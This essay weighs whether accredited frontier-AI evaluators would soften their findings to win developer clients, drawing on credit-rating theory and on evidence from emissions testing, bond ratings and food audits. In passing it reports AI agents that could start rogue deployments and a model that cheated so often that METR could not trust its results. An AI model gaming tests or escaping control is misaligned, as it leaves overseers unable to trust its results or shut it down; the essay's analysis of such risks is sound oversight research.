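# Would accredited evaluators of frontier AI models compete by being lenient?

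## Who tests frontier AI models and what accreditation means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a handful of companies build them. These developers test their own models before release and publish much of what they find. Outside organisations have also tested the models since at least 2023. These evaluators run their own tests or check a developer's safety practices, then report what they found. Like other independent checks, their work is useful because a developer gains from a reassuring answer, and its customers and regulators see too little to judge that answer for themselves. Publishing more would only partly help because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, many of the details that matter for safety are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. Experts with access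 to those details therefore have to examine them and reach a conclusion that other people can rely on.

### An evaluation from start to finish

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published before it changed its name in February 2025, describes four basic methods. The cheapest is a large set of questions, with a second AI model marking the answers against an expert's grading scheme. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and a job of many steps, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. In red teaming, specialists spend hours or days testing what they can get out of the model and whether its safeguards hold. Uplift studies compare how people do on a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. At the time, the institute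 estimated that a light, automated round would take one to two weeks and a full round with red teaming several weeks.

For example, METR, an American non-profit that has probably done more of this work in public than anyone else, carried out an unusually broad exercise early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes each step of the exercise.

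Each company first let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's raw chain of thought. This is the text a model produces while working through a problem, and developers often hide it from customers. Each company also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast capabilities were improving.

METR then ran its own evaluations on these models and on public ones. It also used information from the companies, the published literature, and the results of a separate red-teaming exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm could the agents do?), motive (might they try?) and opportunity (would the safeguards stop them?).

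METR first wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then used the cleared material to write one public report on all four. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and in response to their comments it made small edits for accuracy or to add information. In the published report, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down, a limit that would probably loosen within months.

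Most evaluations are narrower than this, and the developer's role in the last steps varies. METR (2026) reported in June on a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final version, a "railfree" variant and the raw chain of thought, and METR gave the model software tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete half the time. The model cheated so often that METR did not regard any of the resulting figures as robust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it was published. METR's understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed no conclusions at their request.

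In a third kind of work, an evaluator reviews a developer's claims without running new tests on its models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since emerged to support it. The episode is relevant to leniency because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation but still told the public that the company's case did not hold up.

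The deepest and newest assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

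### The evaluators and their few clients

METR is one of perhaps a dozen evaluators that are mentioned repeatedly. Apollo Research, a safety lab, focuses on whether models deceive or scheme. SecureBio works on biological threats. Transluce, a non-profit, studies how models behave and recently found that they adapt their answers to who they infer the user is. Large consultancies have entered the field as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients.

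Governments do some of the testing themselves. UK AISI has tested models from the major companies, several of them before release, and began joint testing with its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several evaluators often test the same release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model in September, includes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, and a UK AISI evaluation of how well humans can monitor the model's reasoning. This suggests that evaluators supplement one another at least as much as they compete.

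Few people can audit frontier AI models, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they do not understand. That is hard to do when developers are hiring from the same pool. AI companies and safety officials acknowledged to Curi, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), that the research community is small and close-knit, and that people move between the two sides.

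There are even fewer clients than evaluators. A client here is a developer that picks an evaluator and gives it access, whether or not it pays. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models. METR's published list of model evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did twelve of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three, on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the developers' involvement. Google and Meta joined the four-company exercise, so the number of clients is growing, but the likely American clients are still only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

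### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

People use these four words loosely, and in the AI debate often interchangeably. An electric kettle helps to keep them apart.

A laboratory tests a kettle by boiling it a thousand times and measuring how hot the handle gets. Someone else decides whether that temperature is acceptable. An auditor visits the factory, reads the records and talks to the staff to find out whether the manufacturer inspects every heating element, as it claims. A certifier is a third party that declares the kettle meets a published safety standard and allows the maker to print a mark on it. Shoppers rely on the mark without having read the standard or the test results. The word "certifier" covers anyone, in any industry, whose pass, rating or certificate other people rely on.

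An accreditation body examines the certifier itself, not the products it certifies. It checks whether the certifier has competent staff and proper equipment, and whether its owners have a stake in selling those products. If satisfied, it formally recognises the certifier as competent and impartial. This is a judgement about the organisation in general, so it does not guarantee that any particular certificate is right. Unless somebody later repeats a sample of the certifier's work, the accreditation body may never learn that a certificate was wrong.

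In AI, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was testing, and its review of Anthropic's risk report was closer to an audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They set out four levels of assurance and say that the best current practice reaches only the first and that the two highest are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators and so have an interest in a larger market for audits, but here they are, if anything, playing down what their own organisations can currently do.

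No scheme certifies frontier models as safe. UK AISI considered the science too young for evaluations to support such certification. Unlike a kettle, a model also keeps changing after it is tested, because developers adjust it and the software around it, so a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Certificates do exist for some neighbouring products. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC that combines an established type of report on a firm's data controls with a certificate for AI agents, renewed through quarterly tests. Accreditation also exists in AI, since Schellman, the firm Desai runs, already sells accredited AI assurance. However, no body accredits organisations specifically to judge the dangers of frontier models.

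Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI evaluators with tiers and specialisms, and above it an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. The law has similar forms of recognition. Registration puts an evaluator on an official list, a licence permits it to do the work, and designation names it as a body whose findings count under a particular statute. California law and a US federal draft bill call an officially recognised evaluator an independent verification organization, or IVO.

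### A profession in the making

Until recently, all outside evaluation of frontier models was voluntary, and in most places it still is. During 2026, legislators and companies have been trying to make it something like a recognised profession. By September, state legislatures, Congress, the executive branch and the industry itself had all put forward schemes, which the Center for Democracy and Technology surveys in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). At the end of that month, the six American developers signed a White House accord. Its main points, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, are independent audits and strong internal controls. In early December, they also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,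 notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. As of 6 December, accreditation for frontier evaluators does not yet exist, so no accredited evaluators are competing for clients.

Developers largely choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists writes that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. That overstates it a little, since METR has worked on DeepSeek and Qwen uninvited, but it fairly describes any evaluation that needs inside access. The accord's signatories also did not settle who may carry out evaluations. Desai objects that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour, and recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would stand to gain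 from such rules, but the gap is real, and accreditation would close part of it by keeping out incompetent and obviously compromised evaluators.

At present, a developer that hires an obscure or friendly evaluator has to explain the choice to anyone who asks. Under an official accreditation scheme, every accredited evaluator would satisfy the requirement equally well. They would differ only in ways the accreditation does not record, such as how hard they press an unwelcome finding, and developers might then choose the most lenient.

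## What leniency competition is and when it pays an evaluator

In a 2023 online forum discussion among people who follow AI safety, one participant imagined a rule requiring AI companies to hold a certificate from a government-approved evaluator before training or releasing certain models, and asked whether more lenient evaluators would then win a larger share of the market. The participant thought the opposite was also possible, since companies that feared an embarrassing failure might pay for a real search for faults, and evaluators would compete to be the best at finding them. Another participant replied that the worry was plausible but that people in the field seemed confident it would not come true, perhaps because developers wanted good tests and few groups offered them.

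Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* that if a licensing scheme required an accredited organisation to evaluate every AI system before its release, evaluators with lower standards would attract more customers. They expected the problem to worsen over time. An evaluator that reports few risks has little reason to invest in looking for them, so its methods decay, while the developer gets used to clean reports and becomes more resentful of unwelcome ones. Some evaluators might try to look rigorous by reporting minor risks that have no consequences for the developer. Whether any of this happens depends on how much an evaluator gains and risks by being lenient.

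### Leniency and its neighbours

Leniency competition occurs when certifiers win or keep clients by giving milder findings than the evidence supports, and rivals follow. Suppose a developer, Alder, needs an accredited evaluator's report on whether its new model refuses to help with computer attacks. An evaluator, Birch, gets past the model's safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts, and its testers want to call the safeguards weak. Birch's managers know that a rival, Cedar, called safeguards that failed as often "adequate" last spring and has since taken two of Birch's clients, so they change "weak" to "adequate".

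The managers were catering when they softened their own finding in that report to please a client. Catering does not require a rival. If Birch were the only accredited evaluator, it might still soften the word because Alder had hinted that it would share less information next time. Leniency competition is the wider process in which a market rewards and spreads catering.

In shopping, the client selects which report to publish. Alder hires Birch, Cedar and a third evaluator, and all three report what they honestly believe. Alder then publishes the mildest report and withholds the other two. The public gets a skewed picture, though no evaluator has done anything wrong.

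Scope narrowing happens earlier, when the two sides agree on what to test. Alder's staff know that the safeguards fail when an attacker writes in Welsh. Birch agrees to test in English only and truthfully reports that the model resisted every attack in the test. This is probably the easiest way for a careful evaluator to be lenient, since nobody has to lie and the report contains no false statement that someone could later point to.

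An evaluator can also write a mild report without meaning to favour the developer. Cedar might look at Birch's 12 successes and sincerely call the safeguards adequate because each one took an expert several hours, whereas Birch thinks that one success is enough for a criminal. That is honest disagreement if Cedar would write the same about a company that was never going to hire it again. Or Cedar's testers might be incompetent, and report that the safeguards hold after last year's tricks fail. Poor testers will often err in the developer's favour because they miss faults. A developer could therefore get a mild report by picking a bad evaluator, even if that evaluator doesn't deliberately soften its findings.

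Price cutting is a different case. Suppose Cedar wins Alder's business by offering three days of testing at a third of Birch's price. Alder may only want to save money, but three days of testing will usually find less than three weeks would, so price competition can lead to mild reports even if nobody set out to buy them.

These reports may all look alike to outsiders. Telling them apart requires knowing what the evaluator would have written if the client could not reward it, and usually only the evaluator's own staff know that.

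### Five premises

The argument that accredited evaluators would compete by being lenient needs five premises.

1. Developers can choose among evaluators. If somebody else made the choice, a mild evaluator would get no more work than a strict one.
2. Evaluators gain from being chosen, whether in fees or in something else they need, such as access to unreleased models.
3. Developers prefer milder findings.
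4. Mildness is hard to detect. Readers of a report cannot easily tell that the evidence supported a harsher one.
5. The penalty for mildness is smaller than the gain, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

The developers' preference for mild findings seems the weakest of these, but a developer can want a harsh report for its engineers and a mild one for the public and the regulator. The argument depends only on the second preference, so it is compatible with the forum participant's point that a developer afraid of an accident has every reason to want its evaluator to find the faults.

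If all five premises hold, an evaluator that cares only about its income will soften its findings. Real evaluators care about other things too, as METR's public criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests. But an evaluator's integrity protects its own reports better than it protects the market as a whole. Suppose Cedar's staff sincerely hold lower standards than Birch's, and developers prefer Cedar. Cedar then grows and Birch shrinks, so the average report becomes milder although nobody has changed their mind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' conclusion that some of the worst evaluators would capture the market requires only this kind of selection.

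### When softening pays

The temptation for a single evaluator fits on one line. Softening a finding pays when

d × V > q × L

where d is the rise in the chance of keeping the client, V is the value of that client's future business, q is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if exposure comes.

In a made-up example, Birch has five clients, each worth $4 million in future business. It has a 60% chance of keeping Alder's account if it reports harshly and a 90% chance if it reports softly, so d is 0.3 and softening brings an expected gain of $1.2 million (0.3 × $4 million). If the truth comes out, Birch loses its other four clients, so L is $16 million. Softening therefore pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 7.5% ($1.2 million ÷ $16 million). At 5%, the expected loss is $0.8 million and Birch comes out $0.4 million ahead. At 10%, the expected loss is $1.6 million and Birch would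 do better to tell the truth.

The example assumes that Alder stays with Birch after the scandal. If Alder leaves as well, the threshold falls to about 6%. The example also leaves out scruples and the staff who might resign rather than sign a soft report. Both make softening less attractive, and for some evaluators they may be enough to rule it out.

Rivals affect the calculation through d. If Alder had to use Birch whatever Birch wrote, a soft report would not make the account any safer, so d would be close to zero and almost any risk of exposure would be enough to deter Birch. If Alder can choose among several accredited evaluators, Birch can lose the account by writing a harsh report. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found a similar pattern in New York State in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013): garages that tested vehicle emissions were more likely to lose the customers they failed when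 they had more competitors.

Competition may also change L, and it may do harm even when every finding is honest. Economists have worked out both effects most carefully for credit rating agencies. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and they earn most of their income from the issuers, the companies whose debt they rate.

### Why two raters can do worse than one

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) starts with one rater and one issuer that wants to sell an investment. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only a bad one can default.

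The rater announces its fee, examines the investment and receives a signal of its quality that is right more often than not. It then tells the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. A bad rating would lower the investment's price, so the issuer never pays for one, and the rater earns its fee only if it proposes a good rating.

The issuer then sets a price, and investors decide whether to buy one unit, two or none. They want two units of a good investment but only one of an investment they are unsure about. Sophisticated investors know how the rater earns its money and allow for it, while trusting investors believe any published rating. If the investment defaults, all investors learn whether the rater lied, and if it did, they ignore its ratings from then on.

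The rater's decision has the same form as Birch's, except that the fee replaces d × V, because an honest "bad" rating is certain to lose the fee. The rater lies when the fee exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the value of its future business. When there are more trusting investors, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, so the rater can charge a higher fee and is more tempted to lie. Even a rater with no competitors will inflate its ratings if the fee is high enough.

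If there are two raters and both are honest, sometimes one receives a good signal and the other a bad one. The signals cancel out, so investors should buy one unit. But the issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors respond by buying two units at a high price. Sophisticated investors infer from the missing report that something is wrong and refuse to pay that much, so they buy nothing. The second rater's information is wasted. With a single honest rater, a bad signal leaves the issuer with no rating to show, and trusting investors keep their initial beliefs.

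Bolton and colleagues prove that, given enough trusting investors, one honest rater is always better for the market as a whole than two honest ones. They also show that two honest raters are better than one that lies, so inflating ratings does more harm than shopping for them. When all raters lie, investors would be better off with no ratings.

This result is about shopping rather than leniency. When Bolton and colleagues extend the game to two periods, so that a rater's reputation gets its value from later sales, the same condition decides whether a single rater lies in the first period and whether a pair of raters does. Competition gives the issuer more opinions to pick from without making the raters less truthful. Bolton and colleagues also consider a rule that every issuer must buy both ratings. Under that rule the raters have no reason to lie, the issuer cannot hide anything, and the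 market does as well as the raters' information allows. The problem therefore comes from the issuer's freedom to choose, which is premise 1.

In the model, the issuer controls publication. OpenAI had a limited version of this control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to pass a confidentiality check at the company. The model would fit exactly if a developer commissioned several private assessments and published one.

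Readers of AI evaluations are probably more trusting than investors. They may not know how many evaluators a developer approached, so they have no reason to suspect that a report is missing. Accreditation could make this worse. Bolton and colleagues note that even professional fund managers may behave like trusting investors if regulation obliges them to hold highly rated assets. Similarly, a regulator that must accept reports from any accredited evaluator has to take them at face value, even if its officials distrust the evaluator.

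The credit-rating model fits AI evaluators poorly in two respects. First, a rating in the model is a single word, whereas an evaluator can publish fifty pages whose details contradict a reassuring summary, and a sophisticated reader will find them. This matters less if the law requires only a pass. Second, the model assumes that a default always reveals whether the rater lied, which Bolton and colleagues call somewhat extreme. This difference makes AI evaluators look worse, because a frontier AI model may do no visible harm for years after a lenient report, and if it does cause harm, outsiders will struggle to show that the evaluator knew of the danger.

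### When reputation keeps a rater honest

The usual defence of raters is that they would be foolish to risk their reputation for one fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) uses a model with a single rater and many periods to find out when that defence works. *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* (Lo, 2012) builds on that model and explains the mechanism clearly.

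The rater is either honest, and always reports the truth, or opportunistic, and reports whatever earns it the most over time. Nobody else can see which type it is, and its reputation is the probability that others assign to its being honest. In each period a new company arrives with a project, and the rater can see whether the project is good or bad. Investors finance the project only if the rating is good, and the rater is paid only if they finance it.

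An opportunistic rater that meets a bad project can call it good and take the fee, but investors later discover the truth and the rater loses all its future business. Or it can call the project bad, which earns nothing now but improves its reputation, since an honest rater would have done the same. The cost of lying is the future income that a good reputation brings. In Lo's version, an opportunistic rater will lie at least some of the time if there are enough bad projects or if it cares too little about the future.

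Mathis and colleagues found that reputation disciplines a rater only if the rater earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the rater is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

That last finding makes sense because investors discount the good ratings of a rater they already doubt, which reduces what it can earn by lying. They barely discount the ratings of a rater they trust, so it can earn more by lying. A rater may therefore spend years building a good reputation and then exploit it for profit.

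An evaluator's other income also affects whether leniency pays. Suppose Birch earns $20 million from routine security audits besides its income from five AI clients. It has no chance to cheat on the audits but would lose that work too in a scandal. L rises from $16 million to $36 million, the gain from pleasing Alder stays the same, and the threshold drops from 7.5% to about 3.3%. By this reasoning, a large firm for which frontier AI is a sideline has more to lose than a specialist that depends on it, as long as a scandal in its AI work would drive away its other customers.

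Mathis and colleagues studied only one rater. Lo adds a second, and the two compete by setting fees. Most of a rater's profit comes from good projects, and competition drives down the fees on them. This makes a good reputation worth less, while the profit from lying stays the same, so both raters lie more often. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which each issuer can approach only one rater and so cannot shop for ratings. Competition gives each rater more reason to protect its reputation, because the one with the better reputation wins projects that investors would not finance on the other's rating. But the two also share the market, so each has less future business to protect. In the paper's numerical solutions, the second effect is generally larger, and two raters inflate ratings more than one. The exception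 is when the two have similar reputations. Small changes in reputation then move a lot of business, and inflation is lower.

Competition can also improve quality, as in a model by the economist Johannes Hörner that Lo cites, where sellers of ordinary goods lose disappointed customers to other sellers. Leniency competition probably differs because the people who rely on an evaluation don't choose the evaluator. An investor who relied on a bad rating has no say in which agency the next issuer hires, and a member of the public who relied on a lenient AI report has no say in who evaluates the next model.

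These models of reputation partly fit AI evaluators. Outsiders cannot see whether an evaluator is principled or opportunistic, so they have to judge it by its record. Evaluators that earn most of their income from frontier evaluations also lack the protection of other income. But the rater in these models knows for certain whether a project is good, whereas an AI evaluator works from uncertain evidence and can always claim an honest mistake. In the models, the truth also comes out as soon as investors have financed a project, and exposure ruins the rater. The models therefore probably overstate how much an AI evaluator risks by being lenient.

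Other differences could make leniency more or less profitable. An evaluator on an ordinary contract is paid whatever it finds, so a harsh finding risks the next contract but not the current one. The companies in the models of Lo and of Camanho and colleagues seek a rating only once, so they can't punish a strict rater by taking their next project elsewhere. A developer can, which is why Birch has to account for d.

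The assumption that matters most for accreditation is that a rater's findings have value only while people believe them. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, contrast this with the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's "regulatory license" view. From 1975, American regulators gave special weight to ratings from officially recognised agencies, so a high rating from one of them made a bond cheaper for regulated investors to hold, whether or not the rating was accurate. On this view the agencies were selling permission, and because one agency's permission was as good as another's, they would compete by rating generously. Jeon and Lovo think both views have some truth in them.

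An accredited AI evaluator would also be selling something its clients need by law. If Birch's soft report came to light, its other clients would have no reason to leave as long as the regulator still accepted its signature. If only two of the four left, L would fall to $8 million, and softening would pay at any chance of exposure below 15%. The loss would then depend mainly on whether the accreditation body was willing to strike Birch off, since the market might impose little loss on its own. Jeon and Lovo point out that the big rating agencies remained very powerful even after they lost their reputation in the financial crisis.

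## What happened in other markets where certifiers compete

We can't tell from these models how often or how much certifiers soften their findings in practice. Economists have tried to measure this in a few markets, mostly by comparing certifiers that have many rivals with certifiers that have few. In vehicle testing, corporate bond ratings and food-safety audits, findings were more lenient where competition was stronger, though economists dispute the cause for bonds. In insurer ratings and sports-card grading, new certifiers were stricter or more precise than the established one.

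### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. Drivers choose the garage and pay for the test, so the arrangement resembles a market of accredited evaluators more closely than most. Bennett and colleagues obtained the records of 28,001,355 computerised tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. During that period, the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less.

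Test fees matter little to a garage compared with income from repairs and servicing. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, would spend an estimated $2,200 a year on repairs and servicing, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross margin. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Leniency therefore helps a garage keep its repair customers, much as it would help an evaluator win its next contract.

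Bennett and colleagues counted the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each garage. The average count was 1.6. They tested whether cars passed more often at garages with higher counts.

Overall, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, equivalent to about one failing car in 80. The comparison is with failing cars because most cars are clean and would pass anywhere. The first rival had roughly three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the sixth, though the estimates are reliable only up to the fifth. Bennett and colleagues calculate that if no garage had had a nearby rival, cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years, about 2% on top of the roughly two million they did fail.

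Garages cluster in cities, where cars may be newer or have fewer miles on them, so differences between the cars might explain the effect. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared cars of the same make and model, allowing for age, mileage, district and year of the test. With these adjustments, the effect rose from 0.072 to 0.089 points.

The study also covered 442 facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments, universities and electricity companies. These facilities don't compete for customers, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. This counts against the idea that areas with many garages have cleaner cars, or that mechanics there learn tricks from one another.

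A difference in the inspection rules made it possible to test this in another way. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer. The car must then be driven for a while before the computer finishes its self-checks, and an inspector can see which ones are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars up to model year 2000 but only one on later cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.254 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer cars.

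Cheating accounts for this better than any innocent explanation does, but that isn't proof. The comparison covers all cars on each side of the cut-off, even those many years away from it. Older cars fail more often, so a garage that wants to please its customers has more chances to help those cars pass, including through honest repairs.

Garages responded less to competition when their customers were less likely to leave. Where other garages were nearby, owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch, and rivals had no measurable effect on the pass rates of luxury cars. In the inequality d × V > q × L, d was smaller for these customers, and so was the reward for leniency.

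In Bennett and colleagues' figures, new garages are the most sensitive to competition, but they are more lenient than established ones only when they have five or more rivals within two blocks. With no rivals nearby, a garage in its first year had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than an established garage's. Each rival raised the new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points and the established garage's by 0.07. The paper's description of new garages as leading a race to the bottom is therefore broader than its figures support. New garages also have the most to fear from losing customers, since 40% of them closed within a year.

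Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict garages more than it increased the share of very lenient ones. Among garages that never had another garage nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of the others. The difference at the lenient end was too small to be sure of. This is roughly what we would expect if strict garages in areas with many garages either close or become more lenient.

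The study's main weakness is that garages choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot show definitively that competition caused the leniency. Their measure also misses rivals more than two blocks away, so it probably understates competition. Leniency has other sources too. Studies of the older exhaust-pipe test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, and the effect of one more nearby rival is modest by comparison.

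All this happened while New York was supervising its garages. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Licensing and regular checks did not remove the effect of competition, though nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

### Corporate bond ratings after Fitch's growth

For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), rated nearly all American corporate bonds. A much smaller agency, Fitch, then expanded through mergers and takeovers. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

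*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that Fitch grew more in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's share of ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% among airlines, shipping lines, truckers and pipelines. If competition affects raters, the ratings from Moody's and S&P should have changed more in industries like real estate.

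Moody's and S&P gave more generous credit ratings as Fitch gained market share. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, for example A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for its finances, the effect fell to about one firm in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating, benefited most.

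The ratings also became less informative. A general shift upwards alone would do little harm if investors noticed and adjusted. Investors demand higher interest from riskier borrowers, so a good rating should go with a low interest rate. This link was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch was strong than in those where it was weak.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Agencies classify firms as "investment grade" or the riskier "speculative grade". Speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one. These figures come from one version of the analysis and cover only S&P's ratings, but they are the study's most worrying result because they suggest that S&P had become worse at telling safer firms from riskier ones.

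Issuers shopping for favorable ratings cannot easily explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate practically every taxable corporate bond sold to the American public, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress their opinions. The bonds that Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two, presumably because disappointed issuers wanted a third opinion, so the results don't simply reflect Fitch attracting strong firms.

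Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation, which is the mechanism in Lo's model. They do not accuse the agencies of deliberate deception. Analysts who know that accuracy will earn the agency less may put less effort into it, and such neglect tends to favor the client.

The strongest challenge is that something unseen may have both drawn Fitch into an industry and raised the ratings there. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries and nationwide trends, checked that Fitch's share didn't follow industry profits or borrowing, and predicted its later growth from its 1995 position alone. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the same episode with a further correction for unobservable industry effects. They found no relation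 between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not lead to inflated ratings.

Because the two teams disagree about the same episode, the Fitch study is weak evidence on its own. A finding about the level of ratings doesn't explain why they predicted default less well where Fitch was strong, although the same hidden industry effects could explain both.

Evidence from other countries mostly supports Becker and Milbourn. Hung found in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* that the big global agencies gave stricter ratings after their market shares rose, and that this trend reversed in regions where a local agency gained official American recognition. After the Japan Credit Rating Agency gained that recognition, S&P's ratings of Japanese firms rose relative to its ratings in other countries, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST,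 2023).

The Japanese case is especially relevant to accreditation because what changed was the local agency's legal status. The agency already had about 70% of its home market when the US recognised it, and its share then fell to about 60%. S&P apparently became more generous even though its rival was not gaining market share, perhaps because the rival's ratings had gained new uses.

Hung also found that agencies with larger market shares were more likely to give false warnings of default, so some of the leniency that competition brings may correct excessive caution. In AI, an evaluator that no developer could avoid might likewise exaggerate dangers to protect itself from blame. This is a drawback of limiting competition, and simply comparing how strict or mild evaluators' findings are would not reveal it.

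The evidence from government credit ratings is more mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been relatively lenient, so incumbents may respond to a lenient newcomer by rating more strictly to distinguish themselves from it. Pressure from regulators also appears to have weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

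*Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) reports a similar worry in a newer market. Critics say smaller rating agencies may be understating the risks of the private loans that insurers are buying in growing amounts. This is still an allegation, and nobody has measured it as carefully as Becker and Milbourn measured Fitch's effect.

### Grades for food factories

Many retailers require their suppliers to pass a food-safety audit. One of the main standards comes from the British Retail Consortium, a trade body. A factory chooses and pays an accredited certifier to grade it, and retailers and their customers rely on the grade.

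In *Certifier competition and audit grades*, Zheng and Bar (2023) followed factories under this standard over several years and found that more competition among certifiers was associated with higher grades. An earlier version of the research, summarised by the trade body British Glass, measured competition based on the certifiers near each factory, much as Bennett and colleagues counted neighbouring garages.

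Factories also seem to seek out leniency. In *Choosing Certifiers*, Bar and Zheng (2019) found that factories were more likely to choose certifiers that had given high grades more often in the preceding months. These choices are direct evidence for the third premise of the leniency argument, that clients prefer milder findings.

These patterns may have causes other than leniency. A certifier may give many high grades because its clients run good factories, and a factory may choose it because similar firms recommend it. Grades also rise after a factory's first audit, probably because the factory learns what problems auditors look for and fixes them. Factories tended to return to the previous year's certifier and to choose one nearby, so the search for high grades explains only part of their choice.

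According to AAEA, an American association of agricultural economists, 85% of the grades at American sites between 2011 and 2015 were As, the highest available. A retailer could hardly use an A to tell an excellent factory from an ordinary one. The grade still showed that the factory had passed, and perhaps that was all many retailers wanted to know.

### Entrants that were stricter or more precise

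In 2002 the head of Moody's told American regulators that new rating agencies had historically tried to attract issuers by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an interest in keeping rivals out, and the claim was wrong for at least one market, insurance company ratings.

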